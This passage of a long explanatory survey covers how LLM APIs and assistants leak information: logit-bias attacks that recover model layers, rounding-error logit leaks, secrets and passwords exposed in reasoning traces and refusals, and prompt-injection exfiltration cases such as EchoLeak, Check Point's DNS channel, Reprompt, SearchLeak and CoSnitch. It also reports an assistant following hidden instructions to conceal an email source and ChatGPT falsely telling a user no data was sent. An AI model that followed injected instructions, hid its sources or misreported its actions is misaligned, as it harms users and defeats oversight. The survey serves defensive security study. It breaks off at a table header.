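Removing logit bias would stop the attack, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists without it. But developers use the setting to block unwanted words and control the form of an answer, so Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. That list would need a strict length limit if the API still reported log probabilities after applying it, because suppressing the tokens already seen reveals the next few, as *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* describes.

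Other proposals disguise the logits. A provider could add random noise, which may make the model less useful, or add dummy dimensions that make the last layer look wider than it is. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) also proposes altering the logits to hide the width. Limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt would require pooling records of all users' queries, which would create a privacy risk.

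### The change OpenAI made

OpenAI chose a different remedy. A user reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on its developer forum, that since 3 March 2024 logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported log probabilities. A post in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March. These are users' observations rather than an announcement, but they fit Carlini and colleagues' statement that OpenAI and Google both modified their APIs after learning of the attack.

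After the change, developers could use both settings in one query, but the API reported the log probabilities from before the bias was applied. In the worked example, a bias of 9 would still make the model write the hidden token, but the token wouldn't appear on the list of most likely tokens because the bias wouldn't affect that list.

This stopped the fast attack and kept most of what developers wanted, but some lost a legitimate use. The user who reported the change had been raising the probabilities of a few chosen tokens so that the API would report log probabilities only for those, and asked the forum for another way to do it. According to the second thread, however, developers could now see the top 20 log probabilities instead of five, and a longer list is less risky when an outsider can't choose which tokens appear on it.

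The slower attack remained possible because bias still affected the choice of token. In 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion* described OpenAI's API as still vulnerable to it. An outsider could record the log probability of the most likely token, search for the smallest bias that makes the model choose another token, and calculate that token's log probability from those two numbers.

### What developers can use in 2026

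As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main APIs, still lists both settings, with the same range of biases and the same limit of 20 log probabilities. According to the page, support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

OpenAI's most capable models no longer offer log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning turned off, which GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The guide gives no reason for the restriction, so it may be unrelated to this attack. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* states more generally that major models no longer support the queries Carlini and colleagues relied on.

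OpenAI is also retiring the models used in the original experiments. It has deprecated ada and babbage, and announced shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for the gpt-3.5-turbo version that cost $800 to measure and 23 October for the version that Finlayson and colleagues studied.

### What log probabilities still reveal alone

Either setting can still leak information when the two are separated. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used a single API call, with no bias, to find out how precisely a model stores its logits, which companies seldom disclose. Each number format can represent only certain values, and converting logits to log probabilities shifts them all by the same amount. They searched for a shift that would turn all 20 reported values back into numbers that a particular format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit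 format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a coarser 16-bit one.

The most likely tokens can also reveal details of the prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits were enough to predict some attributes of the input more often than chance, even when nobody had asked the model about them. This matters mainly when the person who sees the logits didn't supply the input.

Getting further into the model's weights is much harder. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used the fact that most models rescale the row of numbers entering the last layer to a fixed length. This forces the logits onto a many-dimensional ellipse, and fitting that ellipse resolves much of the ambiguity in the recovered layer. The method worked on a model with a width of 64, but the computation it needs grows with the sixth power of the width,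 so a model with a width of 4,096 would need about 69 billion times as much. The researchers considered that infeasible with current methods.

### Rounding errors that expose the missing number

The attacks described so far recover the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that logit bias can reveal the actual values, even when the API returns only the chosen token.

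The leak comes from rounding. In the standard 32-bit format, the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, so it is about 0.0000019 just below 32 and 0.0000038 just above. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the outsider adds 2 to the first and 4.0000014 to the second. The first becomes 32. The second should become 32.0000014, but the excess is less than half the spacing, so the computer rounds it down to 32 as well. If the system breaks ties in favour of the first token, it chooses the first even though the second should be larger.

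Now suppose both logits are 0.125 lower, at 29.875 and 27.875. The gap is still 2, so the probabilities are the same. But with the same biases, both results fall just below 32, where the spacing is finer. The excess is now more than half the spacing, so the computer rounds it up and chooses the second token. The choice therefore distinguishes two cases that would look the same in exact arithmetic.

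Chen and Gong proved that an outsider who knows roughly what range the logits fall in can recover two of them exactly with at most 52 queries. In practice, searching for the right range takes more queries. They ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with three widely used server programs and recovered the logits for all 128 test prompts on each, using about 119 queries per prompt on average.

They also extracted the whole last layer of a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64, again up to an unknown matrix *G*. This took about 14,300 token choices per prompt, nearly all of them to find the gaps between logits. The rounding attack needed only about 260. At the same rate, a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 2.7 million choices per prompt, though Carlini and colleagues' faster searches might reduce that.

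Chen and Gong ran all of these tests on their own machines. The method requires the logits to stay exactly the same each time the outsider repeats a prompt. On two small models, they found that the logits shifted slightly when the server processed different numbers of prompts together. A busy commercial service might therefore be harder to attack, but nobody has measured how many such services are vulnerable.

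The remedy is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. The top logit then becomes zero, and the two cases above become the same pair, 0 and −2, so no choice of bias can distinguish them. Most software already does this subtraction to prevent numerical errors, but doing it after adding the bias is too late because the rounding has already happened. In the paper's tests, subtracting first removed all 2,578 differences that the attack had exploited, and it did not alter the chosen token under any of 9,216 random biases. The gaps between logits still leak, since a developer who can use bias to change the model's choice can also measure how much bias it takes.

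## Assistants told to keep a secret and to explain themselves

Logit bias and log probabilities leaked facts about a model. An assistant built on a model can also leak what its operator, the company that runs the product, has told it. Operators put their instructions in a *system prompt*, which the model receives with every conversation. The system prompt, along with any user files and notes from earlier conversations, is part of the model's *context*, which is all the text it works from when it writes an answer.

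A conventional program can check a password before it opens a confidential file. An assistant usually already has the file's contents in its context, along with an instruction not to reveal them. That instruction is the safety limit, and the model has to apply it in every answer.

Suppose an employer gives its staff an assistant and writes in the system prompt that the Bristol office will close in May and that this is confidential. An employee asks whether to sign a year's lease on a flat in Bristol. If the product displays the model's reasoning, the employee might read that the office is closing. If the assistant gives reasons for its refusals, it might reply that it can't discuss the closure of the Bristol office. Even an unrelated task could reveal the secret, such as when a manager asks for a schedule of summer parties and the assistant leaves Bristol out.

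### Reasoning that repeats the password

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products show users the trace or a summary of it so they can follow how the model reached its answer.

In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could keep a secret from people without a password. Their benchmark, PasswordEval, has 500 scenarios written by GPT-4o. In each one, the system prompt contains a secret and a password, and tells the model to reveal the secret only to a user who gives the password and never to reveal the password itself. The researchers sent one request with the right password and one without it, then used a program to search the answers for the exact text of the secret and the password.

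The tests covered 12 models from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Google. When users without the password simply asked for the secret, six of the seven OpenAI and Google models never leaked anything in their answers. The seventh, Gemini 2.5 Pro, revealed one secret in 500 attempts.

The traces revealed much more. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to protect the title of a campfire story. When a user claimed to have forgotten the password, the model refused to help, but the summary of its reasoning included both the title and the password. In another, the trace from Alibaba's Qwen-3 14B stated the secret and the password, then added a reminder not to mention the password. Sam and colleagues report that such leaks were frequent, though they show the rates only in a chart. They couldn't check OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini because the API didn't provide those models' traces.

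More reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised the share of authorised requests that Qwen-3 14B answered from 88.6 to about 92 percent, but it lowered Qwen-3 8B's accuracy by more than seven points and made that model reveal the password more often. The researchers tested requiring up to ten passwords in a fixed order. Performance generally fell as the number of passwords rose, and reasoning made little difference. They limited reasoning models to 400 tokens per response, so the results don't show what much longer reasoning would do.

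In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues studied reasoning models that act as personal assistants. They found that additional reasoning steps increased the amount of private data in the models' traces, and that this data sometimes leaked into the answer by accident.

Leading providers now hide the reasoning trace, partly to limit leaks. Schneier, in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, quotes later research that found a way around this. Hiding the trace also removes a convenience, because users can no longer check how the model reached its answer.

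### Refusals that give out the password

The smaller models in PasswordEval also leaked in their answers. When the user had not given a valid password, 36 percent of Qwen-3 4B's answers contained the password, but only 1.6 percent contained the secret. The model's overall score implies that 35 percent of its answers withheld the secret but gave out the password. An unauthorized user could have sent that password in the next message to get the secret.

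Sam and colleagues illustrate this failure with a refusal that explains that a password is necessary and then states the password. The larger Qwen models made this mistake less often, the 8B version in 13.6 percent of answers and the 14B version in 4.6 percent.

A refusal can disclose a secret without quoting it. If the assistant tells an employee that it can't discuss the closure of the Bristol office, the employee learns about the closure. Even a refusal without a reason can be revealing if the assistant refuses only when there is something to hide, as the early query auditors did.

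### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't answer "Who is David Mayer?" According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), the chatbot would begin a response, then delete it and display the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Users soon found five other names that caused the same error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

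Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a filter that checked the model's output before it reached the user. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, so users could compare the two services and see that the block was part of ChatGPT rather than the underlying model. An attacker could similarly compare Copilot's answers with its filter on and off.

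The safety limit was ChatGPT's filter for a list of names, and the convenience was a chatbot that accepted any question and displayed an error when it couldn't finish. The error was so distinctive that users could tell whether a name was on the list, even without typing it. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said that any question with his name as the answer made the chatbot "as cryptic as Microsoft Windows' blue screen of death", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024), which he co-founded.

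Users could probably also have tested names in groups. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that including "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, so a user could have pasted in a long list of names and kept halving it to find a blocked one. The news reports describe people trying names one by one, guided by theories about who might be blocked.

OpenAI confirmed little about the reasons. It first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and a spokesman confirmed that the company had fixed the error. OpenAI didn't respond when Ars Technica asked about the names. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several other names still caused the error after the fix.

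Everything else about the reasons was inference, stronger for some names than for others. The best-supported case was Hood, an Australian mayor. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he was guilty in a bribery case, when his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. He threatened to sue, and Ars Technica reported that OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's reporters first noticed the block on his name a few months later.

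ChatGPT had also invented accusations against Turley, an American law professor, but he told 404 Media that he hadn't sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Mind Matters, suggested that he and others on the list might have formally asked for limits on information about them online. Mark Walters, an American radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation, but ChatGPT still wrote his name, so a lawsuit wasn't enough to get a name onto the list.

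Journalists disagreed about how much of this they knew. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood and that OpenAI had never disputed his reporting. But OpenAI's silence only weakly confirms his reporting. The Ars Technica article was also more cautious than its headline, describing Hood's name as "possibly" the first on the filter and complaints as the "likely" reason for the others.

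If the inferences are right, a filter meant to protect people from false or unwanted statements publicised who had complained. The filter also gave outsiders a way to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the name David Mayer in faint type in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A user who didn't notice the name wouldn't have known why it stopped.

### Harmless answers that avoid a number

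A model can also leak a secret in an unrelated answer. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it private while otherwise answering normally. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for 20 random two-digit numbers, and trained small language models, called decoders, to work out the secret from the answers.

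They propose that a model leaks the number it must protect by avoiding it. If the secret is 42 and the model chooses evenly among the other 99 numbers from 00 to 99, ten lists of 20 numbers will also miss about 13 others by chance, leaving about 14 candidates. After 50 lists, 42 will almost certainly be the only number missing. Real models choose some numbers more often than others, but a decoder can learn a particular model's pattern.

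Fairoze and colleagues measure this avoidance, or *suppression*, as

1 − (how often the secret appears) / (how often it would appear by chance).

A two-digit number would appear by chance once in 100. If the secret appears once in 400, suppression is 0.75, and if it never appears, suppression is 1. In a separate test, the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the context. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance on four of six models, but it never recovered the other numbers more often than chance. This suggests that the instruction to protect a number causes the leak.

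The best methods recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82 percent of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44 percent from Gemini, where a guess would be right once in 10,000. For eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41 percent of individual digits, on Gemini, where guessing would get 10 percent. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing detectable at four digits or more.

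The four-digit attack on Opus worked one digit at a time. The attacker asked for random numbers, guessed the first digit of the secret, and then asked for random numbers beginning with that digit. This took four requests to the assistant holding the secret, but training the decoders beforehand took 200,000 requests to the public model and cost about $5,000. The best result on Gemini needed 10,000 training requests and cost $572. An attacker would pay for the training once and could then use the decoder against any assistant built on the same model.

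These success rates are for the most favourable combination of request and decoder. Most of the leakage came from requests for lists of numbers, while creative writing and ordinary conversation revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. Opus also leaked much less in more realistic conditions. When the context contained other numbers and the decoder hadn't trained on the secret value, the decoder recovered 38 percent of two-digit secrets from Opus and 54 percent from Gemini. With the secret on one line of a memory file and a biography full of other numbers nearby, the rate was 60 percent for Gemini but fell to 3 percent for Opus, close to the 1 percent expected from guessing.

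Opus leaked more of the secret number when the instruction to protect it was longer and stricter. A decoder identified 64 percent of individual digits when a long, formal policy forbade the model to output, encode or hint at the number, but only 5 percent when the instruction was simply to keep it private. Guessing would be expected to get 10 percent. GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern, but Gemini leaked heavily whatever the wording. This comparison used only ten test secrets, and the researchers had trained the decoder on one of the other instructions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

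Assistants may leak a secret in ways other than avoiding a number. The researchers also used 178 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and removed every digit from the answers before analysing them. A decoder that used the meaning of the remaining text still identified a one-digit secret 61 percent of the time on Opus. For GPT-5.4, the best clue was the length of the answer, which allowed a decoder to identify the secret 41 percent of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that ordinary conversation revealed almost nothing, although the secrets here were shorter and the researchers used different decoders.

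The paper also claims that more capable models leak more. Its comparison of eight models supports this only weakly, because one of the main correlations loses statistical significance if either of two models is removed. Stronger evidence comes from a single open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, which leaked more after later stages of training.

To close the leak, an assistant hiding the number 42 would need to write 42 as often as it would without a secret. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to do this for short numbers. They don't know how to do it for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the words the model would have to treat normally.

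### Memories that shape routine emails

Many assistants store facts about a user so that the user doesn't have to repeat them. These memories make ordinary tasks easier, but the people who receive the results of those tasks may not be entitled to know everything the assistant has stored.

Fairoze and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and the profile of one invented user. They gave the model everyday writing tasks, with different selections of the user's memories in the context. One email, to a committee reviewing the user's performance at work, mentioned an inheritance dispute and gave the user's blood pressure. A leak like this needs no attacker, because the committee can read the information in the email.

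The same email did not mention two books on adoption that the user had read, but a classifier trained on the model's writing detected that this memory had been in the context. Across 15 memories, the classifier detected the memory 64 percent of the time when it was present and raised a false alarm 32 percent of the time when it was absent. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8 percent of the memories present, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent. At that same false alarm rate, the classifier detected 14 percent.

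The classifier would be a poor way to find a rare fact about a stranger. If one user in 100 had a particular memory, only about 2 percent of the classifier's alarms would be correct, or about 6 percent at the stricter setting. The test covered just one profile. It shows that memories influence text that doesn't mention them, but a single email usually isn't enough to draw a reliable conclusion.

### Social Security numbers from test agents

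An attacker can do much better by telling the assistant how to encode the secret. Fairoze and colleagues built personal agents on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and put a random nine-digit Social Security number in each agent's file about its user. Personal agents often answer other people's messages for the user, so an attacker may only need to send the agent a message.

When the researchers asked each model for the number directly about 350 times, neither revealed it. They then trained another language model to write a message that got the agent to express the first digit through the punctuation of its reply. They used a second message to ask for the remaining eight digits.

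| Result in 70 trials | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First digit recovered | 68 (97%) | 62 (89%) |
| All nine digits recovered | 52 (74%) | 29 (41%) |
| Number also written out openly | 69 (99%) | 0 |

Opus wrote out the number while working out how to encode it. As the last row shows, a simple filter for nine-digit numbers could therefore have caught nearly all of Opus's leaks, but it would have missed all of Gemini's.

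The experiment was also limited because the researchers built the agents themselves, used ten different numbers, and didn't test any outside defences. It shows that a model can refuse to state a number and still follow an instruction that conveys it. The attacker's instructions created the code, so the result isn't evidence that a model gives away a nine-digit number by accident.

### Confidentiality against explanation

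In their published rules, AI developers ask their models to keep operators' instructions confidential, but also to tell users what they can't help with. Both requests are reasonable. An operator's instructions may include unannounced plans, other people's details, or fraud checks that stop working once fraudsters know about them. Users need to know when to look for help elsewhere. The employee with the lease could make an expensive mistake by assuming the assistant would have mentioned any reason not to move to Bristol.

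PasswordEval reports that GPT-4o refused about one in six requests that included the correct password. In one example, it used the same brief apology that its instructions gave for requests without a password. The apology revealed nothing to strangers, but it also explained too little for the authorised user to tell whether they had mistyped the password or the assistant had made a mistake.

An assistant can refuse to help without saying why. The employer's assistant could tell staff that it doesn't discuss the future of any office and refer them to the personnel department. This protects the secret only if the assistant gives the same reply about Leeds and Cardiff, even when no closures are planned. The refusal is then simulatable, because staff can predict it without knowing the plans. However, someone in Leeds can't get a harmless answer about an office that is staying open.

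Questions about whether a secret exists are harder to handle. When Fairoze and colleagues asked models directly for the secret number, some said they had no secret code, while others acknowledged having confidential instructions. Acknowledging them is honest but confirms that there is something to find. Denying the secret hides this but misinforms the user, and users who know that assistants give false denials have less reason to believe one that has no secret. An assistant could instead decline to say whether its instructions contain anything confidential, which is honest and reveals nothing as long as assistants without secrets give the same answer.

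Sam and colleagues suggest avoiding much of the conflict by having separate software check passwords and perhaps giving the model no access to confidential information. An assistant that has never received the Bristol plan can explain its refusals freely, and its reasoning can't reveal the closure. But it can't help an authorised manager with the plan unless the software checks who is asking and then supplies it.

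## Assistants whose outside connections are restricted

Even when an assistant has to read the Bristol plan, the employer can control where the information goes next. It can restrict the assistant and the chat window to an *allowlist* of approved destinations, such as the company's own servers and those of its software supplier. Ordinary software enforces the list, so a cleverly worded request to the model doesn't change which destinations are permitted.

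The allowlist is a safety limit, and it can fail when a convenience feature at an approved destination passes information on to somewhere else.

### How an approved route becomes an exit

Chat windows usually load images automatically, so when an answer contains an image, the browser sends a request to the image's address. If the assistant writes "Bristol closes in May" into that address, whoever runs the server there can read it, even if no such image exists. A single image address can carry a whole password or sentence, whereas the clinic's login page leaked only one bit at a time.

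An allowlist stops the browser from contacting an unknown server directly, but link previews can provide an indirect route. Many chat programs display the title and picture of a linked page, and often the program's own server fetches them. If the browser may contact that server, and that server may contact any website, the browser can reach any website through it, because the allowlist restricts only the browser's own connections.

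File uploads create a similar gap. Suppose the employer approves a large cloud storage provider because its staff keep documents there. An outsider can open an account with the same provider, and the software would let the assistant upload a file to that account because the provider is approved. To prevent this, the software would have to check which account receives the file as well as which provider stores it.

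The least visible way for data to leave is through domain name lookups. Before a computer contacts a website, it uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn the site's name into a numerical address. If the nearest DNS server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server run for the domain's owner. The owner can therefore read the names looked up under that domain, including any data encoded in them, even if a firewall blocks the connections that would normally follow. A name can have about 250 characters. If 200 of them carry five bits each, one lookup holds 125 bytes, and 80 lookups are enough for a 10,000-character medical report.

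An attacker still has to get the assistant to put private information into an address or a file. One way is *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will process, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the outside text together, and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't.

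### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. It searches these for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. The search includes emails from strangers, which is useful when an employee asks what a new customer wants.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a stranger could extract private information from Copilot by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and describe it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

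Some of Copilot's limits held throughout. Only employees could question it, and according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public reports, it couldn't send email on its own. Three other limits stood between the stranger's email and the stranger's server, but two of them failed to detect what they were meant to catch. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, but the researchers had written the email as though its instructions were for the employee, without mentioning AI. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing them.

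The third limit, a content security policy Microsoft had set for the Copilot web page, worked as configured. The policy lists the domains from which the browser may load images. When an answer contained an image on the researchers' server, the browser blocked the request.

The researchers then searched the approved domains for a service they could use. The policy Ravia published has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every address under a given name. One of those 11 covers SharePoint, a Microsoft service on which customers build their own sites, so an attacker can have an address there too. The researchers found a SharePoint function that would fetch outside content, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The preview service in Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting program, was easier to use because it fetched content from any address it received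 and the employee didn't have to accept anything.

The full leak began when an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieved the stranger's email along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instruction to put the most sensitive information it could find into an image address. That address pointed to the Teams preview service, so the browser requested it. Teams then contacted the attacker's server and passed on the information. The employee might have noticed a broken image, but Copilot didn't name the email as a source because the email had also told its reader not to mention it.

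Approving Teams was reasonable if the only concern was whether Microsoft's own service would steal data. But the policy could control only which servers the browser contacted, and the Teams server could contact others. Someone reviewing the list would have seen a Microsoft domain, and someone testing the preview service would have seen it fetch previews correctly, so neither would have had an obvious reason to suspect a leak.

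Microsoft tried to fix the problem in April 2025 and found further issues in May, according to Goldman's Fortune article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025). Reddy and Gujral say the fix was completed in May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, and told Goldman that customers didn't need to do anything and that the flaw hadn't affected them. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that, according to Microsoft's formal disclosure, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. This assurance comes from Microsoft itself, though the company was well placed to check because it runs the servers that the stolen data would have passed through.

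Less is known about what the fix changed. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft began removing the overlooked kinds of links and images from outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers. As they describe them, neither change would stop an approved server from fetching an address for someone else.

### Domain lookups from ChatGPT's code environment

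ChatGPT can write and run Python code to analyse a file that a user uploads. The code runs in a container, an isolated environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Outside developers can build customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, some of which send data to other companies' services. Before a GPT sends data, ChatGPT shows the user the data and its destination and asks for approval.

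The security company Check Point demonstrated a failure of both limits in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026). The container blocked ordinary connections, as intended, but programs inside it could still look up domain names, which Check Point describes as part of the environment's normal operation. Programs commonly find other machines by name, so removing lookups entirely can break software that doesn't need the internet.

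The researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user described some symptoms and uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name. The GPT replied with a medical assessment, as intended. Meanwhile, code in the container encoded the name and the assessment as a series of domain names and looked up those domains, which sent the data to the researchers' server. The user received no request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it hadn't.

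The block on internet access made the approval step less reliable. According to Check Point, the model treated the container as unable to send anything out, so it didn't treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's consent. A reviewer might have thought each protection was stronger because the other was there.

The model could also summarise the PDF, so an attacker didn't need to send out the whole file. A name and a diagnosis fit into very few lookups. The answer to a lookup can carry data back, and the researchers used this two-way channel to run commands in the container and collect the results without anything appearing in the chat.

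A user could have started the attack without a custom GPT by pasting in a prompt from a website that promised better answers or free premium features.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point's report, published on 30 March, doesn't explain what OpenAI changed or say whether anyone else had used the channel before the fix. No abuse has been publicly reported, but no public statement rules it out.

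### A check that covered only the first attempt

Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, leaked information because of a different fault. It could open web pages outside Microsoft, so its protection depended partly on checking what it sent. *Reprompt* (2026), a report from the data security company Varonis, describes how the company's researchers got around that check.

The convenience feature was a link that contained a question. When someone opened the link, Copilot filled in the question and ran it as though that person had typed it. This saves time for people who share useful prompts or automate routine ones. But a stranger could write the question, and Copilot would answer it using the account of whoever clicked. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so it didn't look suspicious.

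Copilot had two relevant protections. It usually wouldn't open a web address without a plausible reason, and it could remove sensitive information from the address before opening it. The researchers got past the first by presenting the request as part of a puzzle. To test the second, they had Copilot twice open an address that contained a made-up secret phrase. Copilot removed the phrase the first time but sent it the second time.

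Varonis speculates that Microsoft's developers limited the check to the first request to keep Copilot fast. If so, this was a combined leak, because the safety limit itself had a convenience built into it. Anyone who tested the check with one request would have concluded that it worked. Assistants also repeat requests in normal use, because pages sometimes fail to load and users ask them to double-check their work.

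After the first successful request, the attacker's server could reply with further instructions, each based on what Copilot had already sent. Nobody could therefore tell from the original link what information the attacker would eventually take. The exchange could continue after the user closed the Copilot tab.

Fox News reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw in its January 2026 security updates and that there was no evidence of real attacks. A Microsoft spokesperson told the outlet that the company had "rolled out protections that address the scenario described" and was working on more. Varonis said that the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was not affected.

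### Two later leaks through Copilot links

In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* reported that a similar link did work in the business version's search page. The attack combined the faults behind Reprompt and EchoLeak. The link contained instructions to search the victim's email and put what Copilot found into an image address. Again, the browser would load images only from approved domains, but an approved service would fetch images from elsewhere. This time the service was Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which lets people search with a picture by giving its address.

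The list Ravia had published a year earlier included both Bing and Teams. Anyone prompted by EchoLeak to check every approved domain for functions that fetch outside content would have suspected Bing.

SearchLeak also depended on streaming, the feature that exposed the lengths of encrypted tokens. Copilot had a filter that turned images in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the filter ran. The filter would have protected a product that displayed each answer all at once.

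Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next Web. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, said in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* that there were no reports of active exploitation.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) again examined Copilot Personal. It reports that an ordinary link only filled in a question, which the user still had to submit by pressing Enter, but an undocumented setting in the link made the question run immediately. The researchers found the setting by asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a question automatically. Copilot named the settings it said Microsoft had disabled to prevent this, and one of them still worked. Like the refusals that revealed a password in PasswordEval, Copilot's explanation contained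 the information an attacker needed.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released its fixes on 18 August 2026. Varonis had found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### Is prompt injection the real cause?

Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that the basic flaw behind EchoLeak was that AI agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". On this view, the image and the Teams preview are incidental, because a model that never followed instructions in a stranger's email would not have written the secret into a web address for Teams to pass on.

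Removing another part of the attack would also have prevented the leak. If the browser hadn't loaded images automatically, the employee would have had to click a link. If the Teams service had refused to fetch unknown addresses, the content security policy would have stopped the image. Varonis makes the same point about SearchLeak, which needed the injected instructions, the late filter and Bing's image search. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post about Ravia's report, Willison (2025) also describes the danger as a combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

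The ChatGPT case is harder to explain as a confusion between trusted and untrusted text. The instructions came from the developer who built the GPT or from a prompt the user had pasted in, and a model is supposed to follow both. Even a model that could perfectly separate a user's request from the contents of an email would have been vulnerable. The same is true of Reprompt, where a link put the attacker's words in the box meant for the user's question. Varonis reasonably calls this prompt injection too, but under that broader definition, some attacks can be prevented without a better model. Microsoft, for example, could make the user press Enter before a question from a link runs.

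Prompt injection can cause harm even when no private data leaves, and an allowlist does not protect against that harm. In another part of the CoSnitch research, Copilot summarised a web page containing hidden instructions and saved the attacker's text in its permanent memory of the user. That text could influence Copilot's later answers, for example by making it tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk.

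The two explanations lead designers to different repairs, and neither has worked well alone. Microsoft's classifier was meant to stop the injection, but a politely worded email got past it. Gruss said that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and there are so many ways in. A rule about network connections is more predictable, but it covers only the routes its designers thought of. For example, the Bing route worked a year after Microsoft had dealt with the Teams one.

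In a table comparing possible defences, Reddy and Gujral judged that a strict image policy would stop data from leaving automatically, but that labelling outside text as untrusted would not. This is only weak support for the view that data's exit routes matter, because they say they ran no experiments, despite referring at one point to "our tests". They also say elsewhere that separating outside text from internal text could have blocked EchoLeak.

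Their most promising suggestion is for Copilot to use only internal sources by default and include outside email only when the employee asks for it. A stranger's email would then seldom be in Copilot's context at the same time as a confidential file, and the designer wouldn't have to identify every malicious instruction or every way data could leak. Software that tracks data as it moves between tools could enforce the rule. But employees often have good reasons to combine the two kinds of source. For example, someone who asks Copilot whether a supplier's emailed quote fits the department's budget needs it to read both.

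## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven systems have little in common technically, but the same parts recur in each leak. The table gives one well-documented example for each system. The last column lists a remedy that a company adopted or researchers proposed, though some of these remedies are only partial.

| Case | Safety limit | Convenience feature | Observable | Information exposed | Cost to the attacker | Fix |
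|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
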